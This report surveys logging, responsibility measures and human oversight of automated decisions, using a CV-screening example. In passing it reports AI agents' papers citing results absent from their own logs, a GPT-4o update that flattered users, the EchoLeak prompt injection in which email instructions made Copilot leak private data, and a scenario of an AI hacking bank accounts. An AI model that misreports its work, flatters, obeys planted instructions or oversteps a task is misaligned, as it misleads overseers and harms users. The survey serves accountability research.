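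| Allowing one day for checks | Head of hiring | Executive | Staff timetable |
| Extracting facts from the CV | Software | Vendor's engineers | The CV, but not the extracted facts |
| Computing the score of 57 | Software | Vendor's engineers | The score |
| Comparing 57 with 60 | Software | Head of hiring, by moving the cut-off | "Rejected", with the date |
| Letting the result stand | Recruiter | Head of hiring, by allowing more time | None |
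| Sending the rejection letter | Software | Recruiter, until it went out | Copy of the letter |

Software performs five of the twelve steps, but the third column still names a person for each of them. The recruiter's row has no record because the tool saves a result only when someone changes it. A file she studied for ten minutes therefore looks the same afterwards as one she never opened. If the applicant complains, neither the recruiter nor the employer can prove whether she did her job. Singh and colleagues note that good records can clear people as well as incriminate them.

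### What a log has to hold

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) lists twelve steps for which an organisation should consider keeping records. Its list is broader than Lehr and Ohm's eight steps because it includes purchasing and impact assessment before the data work, and audit and disclosure after the decision. It also stresses the need to record what staff and software actually do, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual.

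For the rejection itself, an investigator would need at least:

- the CV as the applicant uploaded it, and the facts that the software took from it
- the versions of the model and of the program that reads CVs
- the cut-off and any other settings, with who chose them and when
- the score, the recommendation and what the recruiter saw on her screen
- what the recruiter did, even if she changed nothing, and how long the file was open

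Suppose the applicant complains three months later, after the vendor has updated the model. An investigator runs her CV through the new version and gets 61. With no record of the old version, it looks as if the tool passed her and the recruiter turned her down. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* warns that incomplete records can mislead in this way about where the fault lies.

The extracted facts matter for a similar reason. If the software misread "2019–2024" as "2019–2020", the score of 57 may be a correct calculation from a wrong input, and retraining the model would not help. The length of time a file was open is also useful, but only as an upper limit on how long the recruiter spent reading it. A file open for eleven seconds did not get a careful reading, but the recruiter may have been doing something else for much of the time that a file was open for ten minutes.

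A language model needs a longer log because the same question can produce different answers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what to record: the standing instructions, the user's request, any outside text the model read, its written reasoning and the settings that control randomness. It also recommends a log of changes for each new version. The written reasoning calls for caution because it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

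Even a perfect log of the day would leave out why people built the system as they did. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) argues that accountability requires records of how a system was created as well as how it operated, and describes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Software crashed 37 seconds after launch because a number was too large for the space reserved for it. The software had no use after lift-off, but its designers had left it running in case of a brief delay on the ground. The inquiry found that nobody had fully analysed that decision. It spread responsibility across programmers, designers, requirements engineers, test engineers and project managers, each of whom had looked only at their own part. For the head of hiring, the equivalent record would be a sentence or two on why she chose 60.

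Recording everything is a poor solution because it uses a lot of storage, exposes personal data, and may leave an investigator unable to find the important entry among millions of others. Deciding how long to keep a log is also hard. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. If the vendor's tool relied on a language model with a 30-day limit, the model company would have deleted its copy before the applicant complained, so the employer or vendor would need its own.

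People also need to be able to trust the log, which is difficult when those who keep it may be at fault. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a ledger in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the sequence unless they also recalculate every later code, so it helps if an outsider holds a copy of the latest code. The codes show whether anyone has changed an entry since it was written, but not whether the entry was true.

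### Company boundaries and updates

The employer can map the vendor's steps only vaguely, because the design memo, the data and the code are confidential. Singh and colleagues observed that usually nobody can follow data once it passes from one organisation to another, and suggested that companies write a right to such records into their contracts. The employer would have to negotiate this right when it buys the tool, since it has little to bargain with after a complaint. Gaps appear even when an outsider can read a company's code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the code that recommends posts on the social network and listed the "dead ends" where information could no longer be traced.

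Outsiders may be able to work out little about why an AI system failed, as a flaw called EchoLeak shows. Researchers discovered that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices explained what could happen. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the notices whether the model had mistakenly treated the email as a request from the user or had identified it as malicious and followed the instructions anyway, two failures that need different fixes. Public databases of AI incidents don't provide the missing detail, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions and don't contain the logs.

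Maps also go out of date. A new version of the model can change who passes without anyone at the employer making a decision, so each update should prompt a check of the map. Even with a list of changes, the cause of a problem may remain unclear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company knew what it had changed, but each change had looked beneficial on its own, and it could only suggest that the changes had caused the problem in combination.

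### Do maps and logs help?

Recent tests are encouraging but narrow. *Brain API* (2026) describes a system that checks what AI agents ask to do against a set of policies, and tests its records using six questions of its own that an auditor might ask after a decision. The system's structured record contained the answers to all six, while an ordinary log of approvals and refusals contained the answers to two. This result was nearly inevitable, because two of the questions were about alternatives, which an ordinary checker never receives and so cannot log. No auditors took part, so the test shows that the information is in the record, but not whether a person under time pressure would find it.

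*Atlas* (2026) reports that in an expert evaluation of an earlier tool, structured traces seemed easier to interpret and use than raw dialogue and logs. Logs can also help reviewers find unsupported claims. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* cites a study by Kim and colleagues, who found that most of the papers AI agents wrote on a set of open research problems reported results that did not trace back to the agents' own logs. In the X-ray project itself, one scientist directed a group of AI agents, and the logs recorded who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each step. The logs therefore showed how the work had actually been divided, which a plan drawn up beforehand could not have shown.

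The difference between assigned duties and real influence is the hardest to map. Suppose the employer had two recruiters with the same job description, and one overturned 40 of 1,000 results while the other overturned none. A matrix or role diagram would be identical for both. Their logs would differ, but would not show how many of the remaining results each recruiter would have reached without seeing the score.

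## How much of an outcome is due to the person and how much to the machine?

The recruiter who overturned 40 results seems to have contributed more to who got an interview than the colleague who overturned none. Several researchers have tried to quantify such differences. Their measures mostly concern causal responsibility, so a 17% share doesn't mean that a recruiter deserves 17% of the blame or owes 17% of the damages, which courts divide by their own rules.

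### When the but-for test fails

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works well for the applicant who scored 57. She would have passed if the head of hiring had set the cut-off at 55, so setting it at 60 was a cause of her rejection.

The but-for test fails when each of several causes would have been enough on its own. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives the example of two assassins whose bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. The victim would have died even if only one had fired, so neither shot passes the test, although both assassins are clearly responsible.

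Suppose the employer has two reviewers and overturns a rejection only if both ask for it, and neither does so for this applicant. Each reviewer can truthfully say that the rejection would have stood even if they had asked. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a similar case in which two factories can break a pollution limit without either one counting as responsible.

The NESS test, which Porter and colleagues use, avoids the problem. Either bullet was enough to guarantee the death, and either reviewer's silence was enough to guarantee the rejection, so all four people count as causes. But the test only determines whether someone was a cause, not how much they contributed.

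### Counting the changes

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) replace a yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. A party's degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the party's choice to be decisive. The degree is 1 if the choice was already decisive (k = 0) and 0 if it could never have become decisive.

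The main example is a vote. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter could change the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority could have changed the result alone, so each has degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0.

In the example of the two reviewers, the first reviewer's request becomes decisive only if the second also makes one. That is one other change, so each reviewer has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. With three reviewers who must all agree, each would have 1/3, and if any reviewer could overturn a rejection alone, each would have 1. An employer could lower every reviewer's degree by adding reviewers and requiring unanimity, which would make it harder for applicants to get a mistake corrected.

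These degrees add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to a little under 2 in the 11–0 vote, so they are not shares of a whole.

Degrees of responsibility also depend on which alternatives the analyst considers. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter holds eight votes, enough to decide the election. A second voter has degree 1/2 if the first may split the eight votes 4–4, since the second voter's choice would then matter. If the first voter must cast all eight together, the second voter's choice can never matter, so the degree is 0. Similarly, if one of the two reviewers had orders never to overturn anything, his colleague would have degree 1/2 if the analyst considered it possible that he would disobey, and 0 otherwise.

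Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what the party believed before acting. It is the average of the party's degrees of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

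Suppose a single recruiter lets a rejection stand, and the outcome of interest is the rejection of a qualified person. If she knows only that 80 of the 800 rejected applicants are qualified, her degree of blame is 0.10. If she had also known that 40 of the 150 people who scored between 50 and 59 are qualified, and had looked at this applicant's score of 57, her degree of blame would have been 0.27. Chockler and Halpern do not settle whether to use the beliefs she had or the ones she should have had. They point out that a lawyer might argue for the second, for example against a doctor who never checked a patient's blood pressure before prescribing a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure.

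Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that even the degree of blame leaves out a party's intentions and the other options available. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) note that it also leaves out costs and benefits, which for the recruiter would include the time needed to read more files.

### Measuring what the machine leaves open

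Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, find 1/(k+1) of limited use for designing systems. It applies to one known set of actions after the event, while a designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average over many uncertain cases. Their own measure compares two amounts of uncertainty:

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

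Here Z is the final outcome, Y is the machine's output, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. The share is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the outcome and 1 if the two are unrelated.

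Suppose the recruiter reopens 8 of the 800 rejections and turns down 10 of the 200 people who passed:

| | Finally passed | Finally rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool passed | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Tool rejected | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 198 | 802 | 1,000 |

1. Before anyone looks at the tool's results, an applicant has a 19.8% chance of passing. The entropy of a 19.8% chance is 0.718 bits, which is the total uncertainty.
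2. If the tool passed the applicant, there is a 5% chance that the recruiter disagreed, which leaves 0.286 bits. If the tool rejected the applicant, the chance is 1%, which leaves 0.081 bits.
3. The average, weighted by the number of applicants in each group, is 0.2 × 0.286 + 0.8 × 0.081 = 0.122 bits.
4. The human share is 0.122 / 0.718, or about 17%.

The 17% figure is much higher than the 1.8% of results that the recruiter changed (18 of 1,000) because entropy gives rare reversals a lot of weight.

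Douer and Meyer also use the formula to predict what the human share would be if the person made the best possible use of the machine. The prediction depends mainly on how well the person and the machine can each distinguish the two kinds of case. The human share is below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good at this as the person, and close to zero when it is more than three times as good. When they are equally good, the share is 40 to 60% if both are accurate and 60 to 80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to even a poor human judgement.

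The human share can also rise because of a disagreement about how bad different errors are. A recruiter who thinks missing a good applicant is much worse than the cut-off of 60 implies should rely less on the tool, even if it is better than the recruiter at recognising good applicants.

The score is the same whether the person is in or on the loop, as long as they would make the same decisions in either position. The model doesn't represent time, so it can't capture the difference that matters to Baum and Laux, which is what happens when the person does nothing.

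### What people did and what they felt

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested these predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality-control workers who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the same item. Every student used two systems, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87%. For half the students, the lengths overlapped so much that they could do only about as well on their own as the weaker system. The other students had less overlap and could match the better system on their own.

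| Student | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

(The 2019 paper misprints the expanded formula for the share, subtracting the entropy of the human's choices instead of the machine's. The slip would change the recruiter's 17.0% to 17.5%.)

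The predictions were close except when less accurate students used the accurate system. These students overestimated their own ability and contributed almost four times as much as they should have, which left them worse at telling good items from bad than the system was by itself. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square.

The students' feelings followed the same pattern as their behavior. However, their answers depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. The questions were also narrow. They asked whether the student had used the system's indications, relied on them more than on their own abilities, or could have done as well without them. A student could answer them all honestly and still feel fully responsible for a mistake.

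Students also rated whether a human who uses the system "remains responsible for the classification process", which is closer to the everyday sense of responsibility. Even the less accurate students with the accurate system gave an average rating of 4.3 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, although the ideal human contribution in their situation was 12% according to the model.

In a second experiment, 30 less accurate students used two systems that were equally good at telling items apart, but one was far more likely to call an item defective. That system caught 99.6% of the defective items but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. The model predicted that the students' share would be 12% with the ordinary system and 73% with this one. Across both experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with what students did and felt.

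### Judging a single decision

Inquiries usually concern a single event, from which nobody can calculate entropy. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals. The bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) ask whether people should always have to resign after a failure like this, and offer two measures for judging such cases.

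In the paper's worked example, 20% of the items an operator sees are "signals" that she should accept. The system classifies one item as a signal, and based on that classification alone, there is a 72% chance that it is one. Based only on the operator's own observation, the chance is 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, so she rejects the item, but it is actually a signal.

The first measure is the operator's share of the information. It compares how far the combined estimate lies from the system's estimate and from her own. The combined estimate of 8% is much closer to her 1% than to the system's 72%, so her share is 79%. The second measure is how reasonable her choice was. With the example's gains and losses, rejecting the item had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting it −8.4. Rejection therefore gets the top score of 1, even though it was wrong and lost 20 points. A sensible operator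 would make the same mistake in 8% of such cases.

The second measure has a technical weakness in that its result depends on the units, because it compares options by raising e to the power of their expected values. In the example, accepting the item scores practically 0, but it would score 0.20 if the same gains and losses were written in tens of points, even though the decision would be the same. Both measures also require an estimate of what the operator could see for herself, and few logs contain one.

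### Coin tosses and careful agreement

The average measure gives odd results for some hypothetical recruiters. One who tosses a coin for every applicant has a share of 100%, because the tool's result doesn't help predict her decision. One who reads all 1,000 files carefully and rightly agrees with a good tool every time has a share of 0%, the same as a colleague who accepts every result without opening a file. A recruiter who reverses every result also has a share of 0%, because anyone who knows the tool's result can predict her decision.

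Douer and Meyer define the person's share as their unique contribution, so a person who always agrees with the machine contributes nothing by this measure. The definition is reasonable, but the share is a bad target, because a manager who rewarded recruiters for high shares would get needless reversals of the machine's recommendations. The share also does not measure how accurate real reviewers are.

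People may instead be tempted to leave everything to the tool so that they don't cause the outcome themselves. Under Beckers's condition, they should first make a bad outcome as unlikely as they can, and only then try to avoid causing it. A recruiter who could have prevented an unfair rejection can't escape responsibility by arranging for the software to be its only visible cause.

The degree and the share cover the people who built the tool or chose its settings only if the analyst includes them in the model. In the version with two reviewers, each reviewer has degree 1/2, but the head of hiring has degree 1 once she is added, because her choice of cut-off was decisive by itself. The vendor's manager also has degree 1 if a different target would have given the applicant a score of 70.

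Even adding these people to the information measure may not help. The head of hiring set the same cut-off of 60 for all 1,000 applicants, and because it never varied, its entropy is zero and the head of hiring would get no share. The 83% not attributed to the recruiter therefore includes the effects of choices by the head of hiring, the vendor's manager and the engineers, which the label "the machine's share" hides.

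### Dividing responsibility among more people

Some newer work includes people further up the chain. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) consider systems that decide clear cases themselves and flag uncertain ones for a person. They compare each error with what would have happened if the person had decided every case. If the person would have got it right, the error was avoidable, and responsibility falls on the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism. If the person would also have got it wrong, the error was inevitable, and responsibility falls on the person if the AI flagged the case, or on the AI and the designer if it didn't.

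A test of this method used chest X-rays, with one neural network detecting pneumonia and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism were therefore responsible for 156 errors, and the simulated doctor for 2. Since software cannot answer for errors, the designer must answer for all 156.

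The treatment of the 83 unflagged errors is doubtful, because asking the doctor would not have prevented them. Qi and colleagues admit that this treatment may seem counterintuitive, but argue that an AI system should always consider asking for help. That is a sensible rule about duties, but it does not measure causal contribution. It also seems harsh to hold the doctor responsible for the two flagged errors just because the system asked for help.

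*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility into shares that add up to the total. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have given the first car an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 12% (0.2 × 0.6), which leaves 0.88 of the responsibility to divide between them.

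Mu and Najib divide responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could be counted. If the first car is counted first, its failure to brake raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.60. If it is counted second, its failure raises the risk from 0.20 to 1. These increases average 0.64, and the same calculation gives 0.24 for the second car. The first car, which was better able to prevent the crash, gets the larger share.

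The method suits the screening example because it accounts for how much each person could have done. Suppose the head of hiring could have arranged interviews for borderline applicants, with a 90% chance of saving a qualified one from rejection. The recruiter could have checked the file in her 29 seconds, with a 20% chance of doing the same. Neither acted. The head of hiring's share is then 0.81 and the recruiter's is 0.11. The other 0.08 is the risk that would have remained if both had acted.

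The Shapley value also gives different answers from Chockler and Halpern's measure for the two votes. Each supporter of the winner would have 1/11 of the responsibility in the 11–0 vote and 1/6 in the 6–5 vote. Qi and colleagues object that Shapley values can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task, which may not fit people's sense of fairness when they work together.

Responsibility is harder to divide when earlier decisions affect later ones. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10. Of that effect, 54.4% came through changes in the patient's condition and 45.6% through what the clinician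 and the AI would have done differently in later steps. Blaming the clinician for the whole 82% would therefore mean blaming her partly for the AI's later recommendations.

Estimating the person's and the machine's shares of an outcome requires assumptions as well as data. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain that several causal models can fit the same records equally well but imply different outcomes if a different choice had been made. Researchers can choose the causal model in a simulator, but an employer with a year of hiring logs would have to justify using a particular one.

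Ordinary judgements also depend on how the chain is described. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user had asked it only to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the user's causal role at 51 and the AI's at 80. A second version added a developer who had skipped security tests. Ratings of the user fell significantly, although this version also mentioned that the user had left the AI unsupervised, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. A third version described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating dropped to 25, though the user had done the same thing as in the first version.

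## How much control do human reviewers have in practice?

A human reviewer controls an outcome by noticing that the machine's result is wrong and changing it. The recruiter in the screening example could overturn any of the 1,000 results, but she had only one working day to review them all, so she had little chance of finding the wrong ones. In experiments and real workplaces, reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes, miss many others, and sometimes change correct results to wrong ones.

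### What a reviewer needs

To change an outcome for the better, a reviewer needs information about the case, time to study it, the skill to judge it, authority over the result, and some reason to disagree when the machine is wrong. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, gather such requirements into four conditions. They call a person's oversight effective only if the person meets all four:

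- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't provide it, and neither does an override that the organisation ignores by default.
- Epistemic access means knowing enough to see that something is going wrong and which action would prevent it. Information, time and skill all contribute to it.
- Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is badly short of sleep may lack it.
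- Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly, which includes being willing to make the effort.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is enough. They argue that the first three also make a person morally responsible. An employer that allows 29 seconds per file therefore weakens both the review and the case for blaming the reviewer when the review fails.

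An organisation can easily give its reviewers the wrong intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper, she cannot do both. Similarly, a reviewer who must file a report after overriding the system, but not after agreeing with it, has a reason to agree.

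Even willing reviewers cannot detect some errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the detectability of errors as one factor in effective oversight. The doctors who helped decide on enrolment in the American health programme could examine their own patients, but they could not tell from a single file that the algorithm underrated the needs of Black patients as a group.

### Automation bias and lapses of attention

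Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can make people overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow advice that they had the means to reject. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes a strict measure of the bias that counts only cases in which a wrong output changed a person's correct first judgement. This excludes mistakes the person would have made anyway.

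Automation bias often starts as a sensible habit. If a system is right 98 times in 100, a busy reviewer has good reason to focus on other work, and for a long time nothing bad happens. This can lead to what Sterz and colleagues call "learned carelessness". Long monitoring is also boring. Someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles may have so little to do that any normal person's mind would wander, even after being told to concentrate. Making a system more accurate may also make its reviewer less effective, because errors become rarer.

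Seeing the machine's output first also affects what people notice. A judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant pays more attention to the facts that fit it, an effect known as anchoring.

Even a little extra work can discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI. The evidence on how time pressure affects automation bias is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task.

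### Experiments in medicine and hiring

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
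|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of this drop reflects only the loss of good advice, because the readings used for comparison came with a correct suggestion. The AI product was also imaginary. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that compared results with a baseline. Correct AI advice made a correct decision far more likely, but wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

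Inexperienced reviewers seem to gain the most from a machine's help and to be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of the gain disappeared when the models' answers were biased.

Hiring experiments suggest that reviewers may also pass on an AI system's bias even when they don't share it. *BiasLab* (2026) reports the results of *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which people chose among job candidates with recommendations from an AI system that favoured one race. They picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates, so the imbalance came from the recommendations. An employer could not have predicted it by testing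 its recruiters for bias beforehand.

Experts working in their own field may resist automation bias better than such experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Several of the nine paid online crowd workers to make judgments in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and where such experts did show it, the evidence was much weaker. This is a fair objection to the crowd-work studies, but it doesn't refute the mammogram results, because radiologists read mammograms as part of their job, although nobody's treatment depended on those readings.

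Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only the usual resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it evidently left most of its advantage unused.

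### Public services

Governments wrote human review into their rules before they had much evidence that it worked. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rested on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argued that the policies therefore gave agencies a false sense of security about faulty tools and let agencies and vendors avoid answering for the results. Green proposed institutional oversight instead, in which an agency needs evidence that people can oversee an algorithm effectively before it relies on them.

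Later evidence is more encouraging than Green's critique might suggest, at least where staff decide and the machine advises. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American child protection service. An algorithm gave real-time support to workers deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but did not follow the algorithm mechanically.

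The trial measured the effect of giving workers an algorithm, whereas the usual argument for human review is that people improve on an algorithm's decisions. To address that argument, Grimon and Mills calculated that workers using the algorithm did better in both efficiency and fairness than the algorithm would have done alone. This result is encouraging, but the trial did not test it directly, because no group left the decisions to software.

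### When errors are rare

Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects half of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 3% of the 980 correct ones, introducing about 29 new errors. Together with the 10 errors she missed, that leaves about 39, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed the outputs.

The reviewer is careful enough to leave 97% of the correct outputs alone. But there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so she still adds more errors than she removes. For the two to balance, she would have to change no more than about 1% of the correct outputs, or the machine would have to make about 57 errors in 1,000. A reviewer who was useful when a system was new can therefore become harmful as it improves, even if she works the same way.

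The count weights all errors equally, but they are seldom equally harmful. If letting a wrong output through does more than about three times as much harm as making a needless change, her review is worth having even with 20 errors in 1,000. For example, stopping a dangerous prescription could easily justify delaying a few safe ones.

It also matters which errors she catches. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If that holds for this reviewer, the 10 errors she misses may include the worst ones.

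### When the work doubles

AI can increase the amount of work to check much faster than an organisation can find people to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting them. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

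Total volume grew 3.1 times, because there were also more active developers, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer doubled, and review changed:

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
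| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number without review grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read some of these changes carefully before approving them, but the records cannot show whether they did.

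The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that reversals miss many defects and are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. Perhaps the human reviews that disappeared had been catching few problems, or the automated reviews caught the same ones. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see different results.

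The reviewers kept all their authority but had less time for each change, because an executive had set a target for output without setting one for review. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly they review it, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

### Utah's staged oversight

Utah is trying to reduce human review by plan. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne to adults. The system can select only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of three stages:

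1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a person.

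ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same three stages with different details. In its account, one physician approves the early prescriptions, the later reviews are daily, and the final sample is weekly.

In the first stage, a physician must approve each prescription before it reaches a patient. By the second stage, a patient may already be using a cream when the physician finds the mistake, so the review can only stop a treatment that has already begun. Sampling gives physicians control mainly over whether the system keeps running. If 5 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time, though it would still be a reasonable way to notice if 50 were wrong.

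To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions are the best part of the design because they require someone to decide, based on evidence, to loosen the review, whereas at the software company review loosened under pressure of work.

This evidence may be weaker than it looks. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at the usual 95% confidence level). If there are none in 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. Agreement is also an imperfect test, because a physician who sees the AI's choice before making her own may agree partly out of automation bias. The same doubt applies to the company's statement that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Having physicians choose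 a treatment before they see the AI's choice would be a better test.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company that signed it "fully responsible" for monitoring and forbids it from disclaiming liability for harm from the system's outputs.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, also began with close review. According to Fortune (2026), a doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then 10% of later ones. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot in April 2026. The incidents reported by then were rated from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, judged against the supervising clinicians'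 decisions.

### Designs that improve review

An organisation can ask reviewers to judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think for a while before they decide seems to reduce anchoring to some extent, although people like the system less. The method takes time, so it may be better to use it on a sample of cases than on all of them. It also records the reviewer's unaided judgment, which is needed to calculate Douer and Meyer's measures for single decisions.

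Reviewers can also concentrate on fewer cases. Suppose that in the rare-error example, software picks out 100 doubtful outputs, which include 16 of the 20 wrong ones. If the reviewer's habits stay the same, she now makes 8 good corrections and 2 or 3 bad ones. That leaves 14 or 15 errors, compared with 20 without review and 39 when she checked everything. The result depends on how well the software picks, because nobody will look at the 4 errors it leaves out.

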